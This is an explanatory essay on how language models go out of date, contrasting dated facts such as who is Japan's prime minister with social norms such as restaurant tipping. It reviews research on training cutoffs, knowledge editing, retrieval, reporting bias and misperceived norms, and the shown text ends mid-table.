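# Why social norms are harder than facts to keep current in language models

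## What does it mean for a model to be out of date about a social norm?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing that ends at some date. Governments and manners continue to change after that date, but the model's answers will not reflect those changes unless its developer trains it again or connects it to newer text. The model may therefore present as fact something that is no longer true, or treat conduct as acceptable when people no longer accept it. Outdated social norms are harder to notice and correct than outdated facts.

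Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next word in text. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant. In the later stages, together called post-training, developers shape how the model answers by supplying example answers, having people or other AI systems rate its attempts, and writing principles for it to follow. The training cutoff is the date after which the training text contains little or no material. Coverage of the last months before the cutoff is also thin, because people keep writing about any given year long after it ends.

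### What a social norm is

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave an influential definition of social norms in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). It applies to a rule of behaviour (leave a tip) in a type of situation (a restaurant meal with table service) and a population (people who eat out in the United States). The rule is a social norm if enough people in the population know it and prefer to follow it on two conditions. The first, an empirical expectation, is that they believe enough other people follow the rule in such situations. The second, a normative expectation, is that they believe enough other people think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't. A diner who would tip even if nobody else did and nobody cared is being generous, but isn't following a norm under Bicchieri's definition.

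Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist even when few people obey it. It can also weaken without any change in private opinion if people come to believe others have stopped caring. Either expectation can shift on its own, so a model can be out of date about what people do, what they demand of each other, or both.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) define norms in terms of sanctions, meaning any words or acts that convey social approval or disapproval. They call a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions among strangers encourages it or discourages its opposite. They separate explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Their definition makes a norm depend on how a group behaves and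 reacts, which distinguishes it from some things it resembles.

A dated fact, such as who holds an office, is true from one identifiable date to another. A norm has no such dates. Laws are a harder case, since Leibo and colleagues count them as a kind of explicit norm. For keeping a model current, though, a law behaves much more like a dated fact because it has a text, an issuing authority and an effective date. American law sets minimum wages for restaurant servers, but no statute requires customers to tip 20%.

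A norm is also different from a moral truth. Emily Post, whose 1922 etiquette book became the standard American work, distinguished the two when she wrote, "Tipping is undoubtedly a bad system, but it happens to be in force." A model can describe a norm correctly without judging whether it is good. Leibo and colleagues note that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good.

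### Reported norms and applied norms

"Most adults in this country accept X" is a factual claim about a population. A pollster can check it, and it may be true one year and false ten years later. Someone who says "X is fine" is instead applying a standard.

Language models produce both reported and applied norms. The reported norm is the answer a model gives about what a given population finds acceptable. The applied norm is the standard the model uses in its own advice, wording and judgements, usually without stating it. For example, if a user asks for a weekend budget for Chicago and the model enters each dinner at the menu price plus 15%, it has applied a tipping norm that the user didn't ask about.

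A model can be up to date in how it describes a social norm but out of date in whether it follows it, or the other way round. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of English speakers, who once referred to an unnamed doctor or lawyer as "he" by default and now use "he", "she" or "they". A model might describe that change accurately when a user asks about it, then write "he" for the surgeon in a short story. Another model might always use "they", because post-training taught it to, and still present a ten-year-old poll on the subject as current opinion. A user who asks for a poll figure can look it up, but the pronoun in the story is much easier to miss.

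### Two questions

Compare "Who is the head of government of Japan?" with "How much should I tip in a US restaurant?"

Japan has one prime minister at a time, so anyone can check whether a model names the right person. Japan's parliament elected Sanae Takaichi on 21 October 2025 to succeed Shigeru Ishiba, which made "Ishiba" an outdated answer. If a model still gives that answer, its training cutoff probably explains why.

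The tipping question has plenty of published answers. The Emily Post Institute tells readers of its newsletter, *Etiquette Today*, to leave at least 15% for a sit-down meal even after bad service, and adds that many people leave 15% to 20%. In *I Think Tipping Has Gone Too Far. Am I a Total Cheapskate?*, Lizzie Post, Emily Post's great-great-granddaughter, gives the same range, calculated before tax. She writes that tipping in America "has changed significantly" since the COVID-19 pandemic, with requests for tips in many new places, but later says that from an etiquette standpoint "nothing has changed" in the kinds of tips people should leave.

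Other advisers recommend larger tips. Pew Research Center's *Tipping Culture in America*, published in November 2023, reviewed more than three dozen tipping guides and found wide agreement on 15% as the minimum for restaurant service, along with frequent advice to leave 18% to 20% or more. The Australian airline Qantas tells its passengers to leave 20% to 25%.

How much diners tip is a separate matter. Pew Research Center also asked American adults what they would leave after a meal with average food and service. More recent figures on usual tips come from *Survey* (2025) by Bankrate, a personal-finance publisher; *Tip Survey* (2026) by Omni Calculator, which makes online calculators; and *Fed Up Consumers Cut Tips for Restaurants, Grocery Delivery, Hotels, Taxis/Ride Services* (2026) by Popmenu, which sells software to restaurants. Toast's *Average Restaurant Tip Percentages & Tipping Trends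 in the U.S. (2026)* (2026) covers tips actually paid, using data from the company's payment systems.

| Source | Date | Measure | Result for sit-down restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 2023 | Tip for an average meal, by respondents' own account | 25% would leave 20% or more; 57% would leave 15% or less |
| Bankrate | June 2025 | Usual tip, by respondents' own account | 35% leave at least 20% |
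| Omni Calculator | February 2026 | Usual tip, by respondents' own account | 51% leave 20% or more (sum of three answer bands) |
| Popmenu | March 2026 | Usual tip to servers, by respondents' own account | 41% leave 20% or more; 29% leave 15% |
| Toast | April to June 2026 | Card and digital tips | Average tip of 19.1% |

Depending on the row, a quarter, a third or half of Americans leave a 20% tip. Some of the spread comes from differences in method. Pew Research Center asked about an unexceptional meal, which probably lowered the answers. Its survey reached nearly 12,000 adults, according to its parent foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, compared with 1,000 for Popmenu and 500 for Omni Calculator, which recruited through an online research platform. Toast's average counts only non-cash payments to which the customer added a tip. The largest of these opinion samples is also the oldest,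 and there is no obvious way to weigh sample size against recency.

The series also show different trends. Bankrate's share of people who leave at least 20% fell from 37% to 35% in a year, and Popmenu's fell from 45% to 41% in six months. Toast's average stayed between 19.1% and 19.4% over nine quarters. In Bankrate's *63% of Americans Have a Negative View About Tipping* (2025), the share of restaurant customers who always tip their server was 75%, 73%, 65%, 67% and 70% from 2021 to 2025. Someone who saw only the first three of those figures would have concluded that the custom was declining.

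The expected tip has clearly risen over a century. Emily Post's 1922 rule was 10% in a first-class hotel, with a 25-cent minimum. By the later twentieth century 15% was typical, and the 1997 edition of her book described the figure for excellent service in elegant restaurants as "moving toward 20 percent". But no one can name the year in which 15% stopped being enough, and according to the Emily Post Institute's guidance it still is enough. In a column for AARP, an American association for older people, the institute tells a reader who tips 20% that this is a step above the baseline, and blames payment screens offering 25% or 30% for making 20% look outdated.

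National figures also don't show how widely tipping varies by age and state. Bankrate found that 16% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, usually tip 20% or more, compared with 49% of baby boomers. Toast's average tip for full-service restaurants ranges from 17.6% in California to 21.8% in Delaware.

Bicchieri's two expectations help separate the settled parts of the tipping norm from the unsettled ones. The practice of tipping in sit-down restaurants looks very stable: 92% of customers told Pew Research Center in 2023 that they always or often tip there, and 93% of Omni Calculator's respondents said the same in 2026. The evidence is thinner and less clear on what people think they owe each other. When Pew Research Center asked about tipping in general, 29% called it more of an obligation, 21% called it more of a choice, and 49% said it depended on the situation. Omni Calculator found that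 66% feel pressure to tip when a screen suggests amounts, especially if an employee can see it. This is about the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring a normative expectation. None of them asked people what they believe others expect them to leave, although that belief is half of the norm by Bicchieri's definition.

If a model is asked how much to tip, "15% to 20%" agrees with Lizzie Post, "20%" with the most common reply in Omni Calculator's survey, and "15%" with the etiquette minimum. A model with a 2015 cutoff could give any of these answers, and so could one trained this year. An answer of "10%" would be several decades out of date. A single question like this can reveal a lag of decades but not one of five years, which is a more realistic worry for a model in use.

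### How the concern arose

In 2021, researchers began to write in earnest about how language models go out of date. From the start, they had much better evidence about facts and vocabulary than about norms.

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained language models on text up to September 2017 and tested them on documents from 2018 and 2019. For comparison they trained models of the same design on the same quantity of text, some of it from the test years. Their measure was perplexity, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the words that actually follow. The out-of-date models did 6% worse on one collection of news, 16% worse on a larger one and 8% worse on scientific abstracts, and the gap widened the further the test documents lay from the training period. A model 60% larger made better predictions overall but lost ground at the same rate. (The 16%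 partly reflects the comparison model's advantage: over a third of its training text came from the test years.)

The same team wrote 438 questions like the Japanese one, each asking who held a given government role in a given country in a given month. On questions about 2019, accuracy fell substantially as the team moved the end of the training text further back from that year. When the model could copy the answer from an article it was given, a year's difference in training text did not change the score.

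Lazaridou and colleagues discussed norms only briefly. They noticed that the older models struggled with words such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", where public attitudes had changed. In a closing discussion they argued, without testing it, that a model trained before 2020 might miss the shift in how people talked about Black Lives Matter as support for it grew, and might produce "outdated, biased language". They also warned that newer text could add to a model's prejudices. That problem hardly arises with a list of office-holders, where the later entry is simply the better one. Predictions about politics and sport aged faster than predictions about lifestyle topics, which probably include manners such as tipping. If so, a general measure of ageing text would give little sign that advice on manners had gone stale.

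In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argue that social movements deliberately change language to change attitudes, and that a system built on older text keeps reproducing the understanding a movement is trying to displace. They call this "value-lock".

Later that year, Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind included the idea, under the name "value lock-in", in a list of 21 risks from language models. Besides the doctor's pronoun, they gave the example of "queer", long a slur, which the people it targeted reclaimed as a name for themselves. They also described a possible loop in which people pick up a model's habits of language and then write text that later models are trained on. They recommended continually updating a model with broader and newer text, unless its developers mean it to represent one community at one time. In support, they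 cited measurements by Lazaridou and colleagues, who had shown that models get worse at predicting text written after their training data but had not measured any norm.

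## How do facts go out of date, and how are models updated on them?

Most research on keeping language models current deals with facts that would fit in a database. The usual format has five parts: a subject, a relation, an object, a start date and an end date. After the Japanese parliament's vote of 21 October 2025, the records for Japan's prime minister looked like this:

| Subject | Relation | Object | Start | End |
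|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | head of government | Shigeru Ishiba | 1 October 2024 | 21 October 2025 |
| Japan | head of government | Sanae Takaichi | 21 October 2025 | open |

The first record is still true, because Ishiba did hold the office between those dates. The vote changed only who holds it now. A model whose training text ends in the summer of 2025 may have learned nothing false about Japan, but it will still wrongly name Ishiba as the current prime minister.

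*Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) uses these five parts to define when a date fits a fact. A date is correct if it falls wholly inside the fact's period, incorrect if it falls wholly outside, and transitional if it straddles a boundary. For Ishiba, "March 2025" is correct, "2023" is incorrect and "2025" is transitional.

Some facts go out of date much sooner than others. *FreshLLMs* (Vu et al., 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of test questions grouped by how often their answers change. Some answers never change, slow-changing ones typically change over several years, and fast-changing ones typically change within a year. A further group contains questions with false premises. The same question can move from one class to another. For example, the answer to "Who is Japan's prime minister?" stayed the same for nearly eight years during Shinzo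 Abe's second period in office, but for just over one year under Shigeru Ishiba.

### How often models give an old answer

A model's training text contains many sentences that name Abe, Ishiba and others as Japan's prime minister, often in the present tense. Standard training does not use each document's date. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) describe one result as "averaging", in which a model trained on conflicting statements has low confidence in any of the correct answers.

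In *DyKnow*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024) measured how often 24 models gave outdated answers about 130 current facts, such as who governs a country, who runs a company and which team an athlete plays for. They compared the answers with Wikidata, a collaboratively edited public database that records start and end dates for such facts, as it stood on 18 December 2023. GPT-4 gave the current answer for 80% of the facts, an outdated one for 13% and an irrelevant one for 7%. GPT-3, from 2020, gave more outdated answers (47%) than current ones (42%).

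These scores overstate how current the models are, because Mousavi and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and counted the fact as correct if any of the three produced the current answer. All 24 models are also old by now, so the percentages are a poor guide to newer ones. A more lasting finding is that a model's answers don't all date from the months before its cutoff. The answers of OLMo 1B, a small open model released in 2024, dated from 2006 to 2022, with the middle of the distribution between 2013 and 2018.

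A model can also give the right name but attach it to the wrong years. Ammar Khodja and colleagues built a test called TimeStress from 2,003 well-known facts that were in the past by 2021. They put different dates before the same question and answer, then checked whether the model gave the answer a higher probability after a correct date than after an incorrect one. The five best of the 18 models passed between 72% and 83% of these comparisons, but the most robust model passed every comparison for only 6% of the facts.

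That 6% reflects a strict standard, because each fact is tested with hundreds of comparisons and a single failure counts against it. But some failures were not near misses. Ammar Khodja and colleagues looked separately at facts on which a model passed at least 95% of comparisons. In 5% of the errors on these facts, the wrong date was at least four times the fact's duration from the midpoint of its period, which for an eight-year presidency means at least 32 years.

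Rewording the date also causes errors. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) tested six models on questions in which years such as "2019" were replaced with phrases such as "5 years ago". The models incorrectly answered between 28% and 50% of the questions they had previously got right, although all of them could do the subtraction when asked directly.

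### Where a model's knowledge ends

Developers usually publish a training cutoff, but a single date can mislead. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, estimated cutoffs from the outside. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published since 2021, and kept the 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. DeepSeek-V3 also scored the tested models' answers from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and an algorithm then looked for dates at which the average score dropped abruptly. Pęzik and colleagues have since added newer models to the benchmark's online leaderboard, from which these examples come:

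| Model | Released | Cutoff stated by developer | Drops detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | July 2024 | August 2023 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | September 2024 | June 2024, October 2024 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | August 2025 | August 2022, January 2025 |

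The stated and detected dates nearly agree for Gemini 3 Pro but are seven months apart for Claude Opus 4.5, whose average score was 1.50 on events of December 2024, 0.62 on those of February 2025 and zero on those of June. Thin coverage of the final months probably accounts for some of this, and post-training may too, since it teaches some models to decline questions about recent events. The test also tells models to answer "I don't know" when in doubt, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after the last drop in its score. A model can therefore score low on facts it did learn.

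The early drops are harder to interpret. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that they may correspond to separate stages of training. However, their results show a first drop in February 2023 for a dozen models from nine developers, and it seems unlikely that so many companies ended a training stage in the same month. A better explanation is probably some feature of the questions or of the public web text that the companies have in common.

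Anthropic now gives two dates for each of its Claude models, one for reliable knowledge and one for training data, according to its *Models overview*. A newer model doesn't always have newer training data. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists January 2026 as the end of the training data for both Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8.

### Training with the date attached

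One remedy is to give the model the date of each text during training. Dhingra and colleagues trained a model to predict the words y missing from a sentence x, which means learning the probability P(y | x). They added the year t, making it P(y | x, t), by putting a short label such as "year: 2014" in front of the sentence. The right completion of "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" is Real Madrid with the label "year: 2012" and Juventus with "year: 2019", so the two facts no longer conflict in training.

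Dhingra and colleagues further trained T5, a Google language model, on news from 2010 to 2018. They trained one model on text without dates, one on text with the year attached, and nine on a single year each. They built about 50,000 fill-in-the-blank questions from Wikidata and set aside 70% of them for testing. They scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer and has a maximum of 100.

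| Training | Facts for 2010–2018 | Facts for 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine yearly models | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| One model, year attached | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The gains are modest and all the scores are low, but the single dated model did slightly better than nine models that together took nine times the computation. It also corrected some of the undated model's errors. The undated model named Theresa May, who took office in 2016, as Britain's head of government in 2011, while the dated one named David Cameron. Neither model could predict changes after 2018, and the dated model's advantage on 2019 and 2020 came from facts that had stayed the same.

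Attaching the year made a larger difference when the model was updated later. When Dhingra and colleagues trained the undated model further on text from 2019, it improved on 2019 and got worse on earlier years. The dated model could learn from an equal mix of new and old text with almost no loss on earlier years. After 10,000 further training steps, it matched a dated model retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps.

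A publication date only roughly indicates the date of a fact, because an article from 2018 may describe 1945. Only about 4% of the sentences in the news collection mention a year between 2010 and 2018, so most of the information about time has to come from the label. News is also easy to date, because an article's web address often includes the date. Later researchers have extended the idea, for example by building the timestamp into the part of the network that sets how much weight words give to one another. The evidence from Dhingra and colleagues comes from models with at most 11 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

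### Continual pretraining

Continual pretraining resumes next-word prediction on newer text, starting from an existing model's weights. This takes less compute than training a new model from scratch. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses things it learned from the old text as its weights adjust to the new text. The standard protection is replay, which mixes a share of old documents into the new ones.

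*TemporalWiki* (Jang et al., 2022) compared successive snapshots of Wikipedia and trained a model only on the passages that had changed. By the paper's measure, this worked as well as or better than training on the whole new snapshot, with about a twelfth of the computation. Changes are easy to find on Wikipedia because it keeps every version of every page, but most websites don't provide a record of changes.

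The 2025 benchmark *TiC-LM*, by Li and colleagues, moved the experiment to general web text, using 114 successive collections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. With a suitable learning schedule and a fixed share of replayed old text, continual pretraining predicted unseen web text about as well as full retraining, with 2.6 times less computation. The best share of old text depended on what the model had to retain. Replay mattered a great deal for general web pages but less for some specialised sources, where old material can interfere with learning new material.

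This procedure does not mark which facts have changed. A model updated after October 2025 is trained on articles that mention Prime Minister Takaichi, and has to infer from them that Ishiba has left office but Tokyo is still the capital. Dhingra and colleagues make the same point about updating from unlabelled text in general. Pęzik and colleagues say that deployed models rarely get major updates, because continual pretraining is costly for large models and may make them forget what they learned earlier.

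### Fine-tuning towards a target year

A model's answers may be out of date partly because it gives an old answer, such as the name of a former prime minister, even though it has also learned the new one. *Set the Clock* (Zhao et al., 2024) tested this with 20,000 questions whose answers changed over time, using a list of the correct answers for each year from 2000 to 2023. Llama 2, a Meta model trained on text up to 2022, mostly answered as if the year were 2019.

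As a remedy, the researchers gave the model a small amount of extra training, called fine-tuning. They chose a target year and trained the model on questions paired with that year's answers. The aim was to teach a general preference for that year, so they tested the model on new questions. Fine-tuning towards 2022 improved Llama 2's score by up to 62% in relative terms, even though the questions didn't mention the year. Fine-tuning towards 2010 also worked, so the method can shift a model towards an earlier year.

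Fine-tuning of this kind draws out recent knowledge that is already in the weights, so it can't teach the model about events it has never read about. For example, tuning a model with a September 2025 cutoff towards November won't make it name Takaichi as prime minister. The method works best where the model has a clear succession of answers to choose from.

### Knowledge editing

An editor can change one fact by altering some of the model's weights directly, without changing the training text. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats one layer as a kind of lookup table. When the model processes the word "Japan", the layer receives a list of numbers k, called the key, and multiplies it by its weight matrix W. Later layers use the result, Wk, to produce an answer.

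To replace Ishiba with Takaichi, the editor first searches for a new result v that makes the model answer "Takaichi". The next step is to find a new matrix W′ for which W′k = v, while changing the results for other keys as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, and its solution is:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C is a matrix that summarises the keys found in ordinary text. The bracket (v − Wk) is the difference between the result the editor wants and the one the layer gives now. The second bracket applies this correction strongly to keys that resemble k and hardly at all to others. Multiplying the whole expression by k confirms that W′k = v. The added matrix is called "rank one" because it is the product of one column and one row of numbers.

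Researchers commonly judge an edit by three tests. An edit passes the success test if the model gives the new answer to the original question. It passes the paraphrase test if the model also gives that answer when the question is reworded, for example as "Who leads the Japanese government?" It passes the locality test if answers about other things stay the same, so the model doesn't start naming Takaichi as the leader of South Korea.

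Much of the research on editing uses invented facts, on which the methods do fairly well. Mousavi and colleagues tested them on 41 to 60 real outdated answers from each of four models. Their score combines whether an edit succeeds and whether it holds when the question is paraphrased. ROME scored 17% on GPT-2, 11% on GPT-J, 4% on Llama 2 Chat and zero on Mistral Instruct. MEMIT, a successor that spreads many edits over several layers, scored 33%, 83%, 77% and zero on the same models in that order. Mistral Instruct produced no meaningful text after either kind of edit. ROME also got worse as the number of edits grew, which is a serious weakness in a method for keeping facts current.

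Mousavi and colleagues didn't report locality for these edits, so MEMIT's 83% on GPT-J doesn't show what else changed in the model. They also didn't test whether related facts were updated. For example, when Takaichi became Japan's first female prime minister, the answer to whether the country had ever had one changed too. Editing a model's answer to who is prime minister may leave its answer to that related question unchanged.

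### Retrieval of recent pages

Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system turns the user's question into a search query, fetches some pages, and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The model then answers from the passages. Lazaridou and colleagues had already shown that a supplied article can make up for older training text. Vu and colleagues found that search results substantially improved models' answers to FreshQA. They listed each result with its date and put the newest last, closest to the question.

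Retrieval is the method that users are most likely to encounter. Anthropic's documentation lists web search among the tools its models can use, though an organisation's administrator can switch it off. A search will nearly always answer a question like "Who is the prime minister of Japan?"

The harder cases are requests in which nothing signals that a fact may have changed. A user who wants a draft letter to the Japanese government may get one addressed to Ishiba, because nothing in the request prompts the system to search. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on older, less protective American limits and didn't warn that its information might be old, although the European Union had set a limit at that level in February 2024. Pęzik and colleagues note that models with search can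 fail in the same way if they don't detect that a question depends on the date.

Finding the right page can also require current knowledge. Dhingra and colleagues give the example of a question about the 2020 hurricane season and a passage about the damage that "Iota" caused in Nicaragua. A model that has never seen Iota used as the name of a hurricane may not connect the two.

A model may give an outdated answer even when a search finds the current fact. One method that Mousavi and colleagues tested, IKE, puts the correct fact and some worked examples into the prompt. Its combined score for success and paraphrase was 97% with GPT-J and 92% with Mistral Instruct, but only 49% with GPT-2 and 18% with Llama 2 Chat. These models are old, and newer ones may well follow supplied text more reliably.

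### What the methods take for granted

These methods suit a change of prime minister because it meets five conditions that a change in what people find acceptable may not meet. Some methods depend on a given condition more than others do, and even some facts don't fit the conditions well.

1. The item is separate from others. An editor can close Ishiba's record and open Takaichi's without touching any other row in the table. Knowledge editing relies on this most heavily, and the question about female prime ministers shows that the separation is incomplete even for an office-holder.

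2. It has one right answer at a time. ROME needs a single new answer to write into the weights, and *Set the Clock* needs one to train towards. Test designers often have to tidy the data to get there. Ammar Khodja and colleagues excluded facts that were true in two separate periods, which would rule out Abe, who was prime minister twice. Dhingra and colleagues accepted any of several answers where the periods overlapped.

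3. A dated source states it. Wikidata supplies the correct answers for TimeStress, DyKnow and the test by Dhingra and colleagues, and news reports do so for LLMLagBench. Where Wikidata gave no start date, Dhingra and colleagues assumed that the fact had held since the beginning of their study period. Retrieval also needs a page that gives the current answer, and preferably one with a date on it.

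4. The change is an identifiable event. Parliament voted on a particular day, and before that day "Takaichi" was the wrong answer. The questions in LLMLagBench depend on such events, because a sudden drop in the scores reveals a cutoff only if the answers were unavailable beforehand.

5. An update should leave the rest alone. The locality test checks for this directly, and the term C in ROME's equation is there to achieve it. Replay serves the same purpose in continual pretraining. When a model learns that Takaichi has replaced Ishiba, any change in its answers about Japanese table manners counts as damage.

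## Why does text say so little about when a norm changed?

After Japan's parliament replaced Shigeru Ishiba in October 2025, news reports gave the date of the vote and writers began to call him the former prime minister. A model trained on those reports can put the two prime ministers in the right order. A change in a social norm leaves much less evidence in writing. People state norms without dates and rarely mention the ones that everybody accepts. They also misjudge what others think, so they may keep writing as if a norm had wide support after most people have privately given it up. Old pages also stay on the web, and developers collect them again along with the new ones.

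### Rules without dates

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart uses the example "You ought to take your hat off" to point out that such remarks implicitly refer to an existing standard (*Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, in *The Concept of Law*, 1961). The speaker applies the standard to one person and assumes that the listener knows it. Someone could have said the same words in 1925 or in 1985, and a reader can't tell from them when the rule began or whether it still holds.

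Hart also distinguishes observers, who describe a group's rules from outside, from members, who accept the rules and use them as a guide. Observers such as historians and pollsters usually give dates, but members seldom have a reason to. Advice columns, workplace handbooks, complaints about neighbours and the reactions of characters in novels come from people using a norm, and a model probably learns most of the norms it applies from such writing.

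Laws are easier to date because, in Hart's account, a legal system includes rules that let people create, change or abolish other rules by doing or saying certain things, as when a parliament repeals an act. Manners have no such procedure. Leibo and colleagues likewise argue that no individual acting alone can change what is appropriate among strangers. So nobody can write a sentence that ends a norm, the way an official record ends a term of office.

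The word "former" in "former president" shows that the term is over, no matter how many older sentences call the same person president. The nearest equivalents for norms are phrases such as "old-fashioned", "no longer acceptable" and "nobody does that any more", which are much less reliable. A columnist who writes that holding doors open for women is outdated may be describing what her readers think or trying to change it. Even careful observers tend to say which way a norm is moving but not when it changed, as the 1997 edition of Emily Post's book did when it described tips as moving towards 20%.

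Some norms never appear in text as rules. Leibo and colleagues note that people may be unaware of why they follow or enforce an implicit norm, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. If the acceptable distance changes, a novelist can still write "he stood too close", but the phrase will refer to a different distance.

### What everybody accepts

Writers also leave out what they expect readers to know. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how common something is and how often people write about it. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times, so anyone who took the counts literally would conclude that people murder almost four times as often as they breathe.

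Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons. The first comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to be as informative as necessary and no more. People say "a blue pencil" but rarely "a yellow pencil", because the listener already expects yellow. The second is that people prefer to write about what interests them, even if it is uncommon.

In their counts, "was late" appeared about 369,000 times and "was on time", which describes something close to a norm, about 24,000 times. Where punctuality is the rule, people have little reason to mention being on time, so most of the written evidence for the rule comes from reports of people breaking it.

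People write little about a norm while nearly everyone accepts it, and a great deal while it is in dispute. Once a new norm has settled, they write little again, because following it is no longer worth mentioning. If that is right, a model's training text will contain many arguments from the years of dispute and few plain statements of how the dispute ended. Gordon and Van Durme did not test this, and their examples are body parts, everyday actions, accidents and race results.

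An unstated norm can still leave indirect evidence in text. Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking at what writers take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Similarly, "I felt bad about leaving only 15%" implies that the writer thought others expected a larger tip. A model trained on millions of such sentences may learn the norm.

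Whether larger models overcome reporting bias is uncertain, and most of the relevant evidence concerns the colours of objects. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that earlier models amplified the bias in text about colour, by an average of about 5% for objects that come in one colour. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, put similar questions to the much larger models PaLM and GPT-3, and concluded that very large models can overcome some forms of the bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that, for models that learn from pictures and captions, more data and greater size did not by themselves improve several basic kinds of reasoning that captions rarely express, though it warns that the trend might not hold at much greater scale.

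Colour is easier to infer from text than a changing norm. Ripe bananas were yellow in 1990 and still are, so a model can pool indirect clues of any age. If it pools clues about tipping from the same period, it mixes several norms.

### What people wrongly believe about each other

Text contains only what people choose to write, and they may hide an opinion they think is unpopular. If enough people do this, most of a group can hold a view while believing that most of the group rejects it. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance.

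Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied misperceived norms among young married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly had the final word on whether their wives took a job. In October 2017 they surveyed 500 men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. On average, each man said he knew 15 of the others in his session. In the anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many of the others in his session had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

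The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figures for their session. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had seen the figures, 32.0% chose the service, compared with 23.5% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. The informed men's wives were also slightly more likely to be working outside the home, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

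To check whether the men had told the researchers what they thought sounded modern, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a national online survey of about 1,500 married men in early 2018. Half of them saw three statements about the labour market and reported only how many they agreed with. The other half saw the same three plus the one about women's work. The difference between the two average counts gives the share who agree with the added statement, without any man revealing his own answer. It came to 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly. In this sample, 92% of the men underestimated support.

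In a further survey in 2020, men who very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives underestimated support by 40 points on average, while those who discussed it very often were off by only 4 points. Silence may cause the error, or men who expect disapproval may keep quiet. Bursztyn and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data. They also suggest that lack of conversation may matter more where the mass media fail to convey which values prevail.

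They did not examine any text, so applying their results to language models is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. A man who keeps an opinion from his neighbours is unlikely to publish it under his own name, and a journalist who shares the general misjudgement will write for the audience he imagines. A model trained on such writing would learn what people suppose others think. The title of *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide* (2026) hints that models do learn this well. Perceived support can differ a good deal from actual support.

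Whether such a model is out of date depends on the question. If it had estimated Saudi men's support at 60%, it would have been far too low about their own opinions but nearly right about the support they assumed among other men. Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a norm includes such beliefs about others, which can change very quickly. The men in Riyadh revised theirs after seeing a chart, and their behaviour changed with no sign that their own opinions had to change too. A norm that changes this way may leave almost no evidence in writing beforehand.

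The error is found outside Saudi Arabia too. Bursztyn and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated other white Americans' support for racial segregation. The error also varies by question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of male and female students in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimate but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. A developer therefore can't correct for misperception by adding a fixed number of points.

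### Old pages in new collections

A model with a recent training cutoff may still have learned mostly from older text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) studied this using about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily edited pages. They collected the version of each page from every month between April 2016 and April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Lower perplexity means the model found the text more predictable, so the month with the lowest perplexity shows which versions best match what the model learned. They call that month the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

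| Model | Newest relevant training text | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo | Wikipedia copy of March 2020 | March 2020 |
| FalconRW | Web pages collected up to February 2023, excluding Wikipedia's own site | Around January 2020 |
| RedPajama | Wikipedia copy of March 2023 | Mid-2019 |

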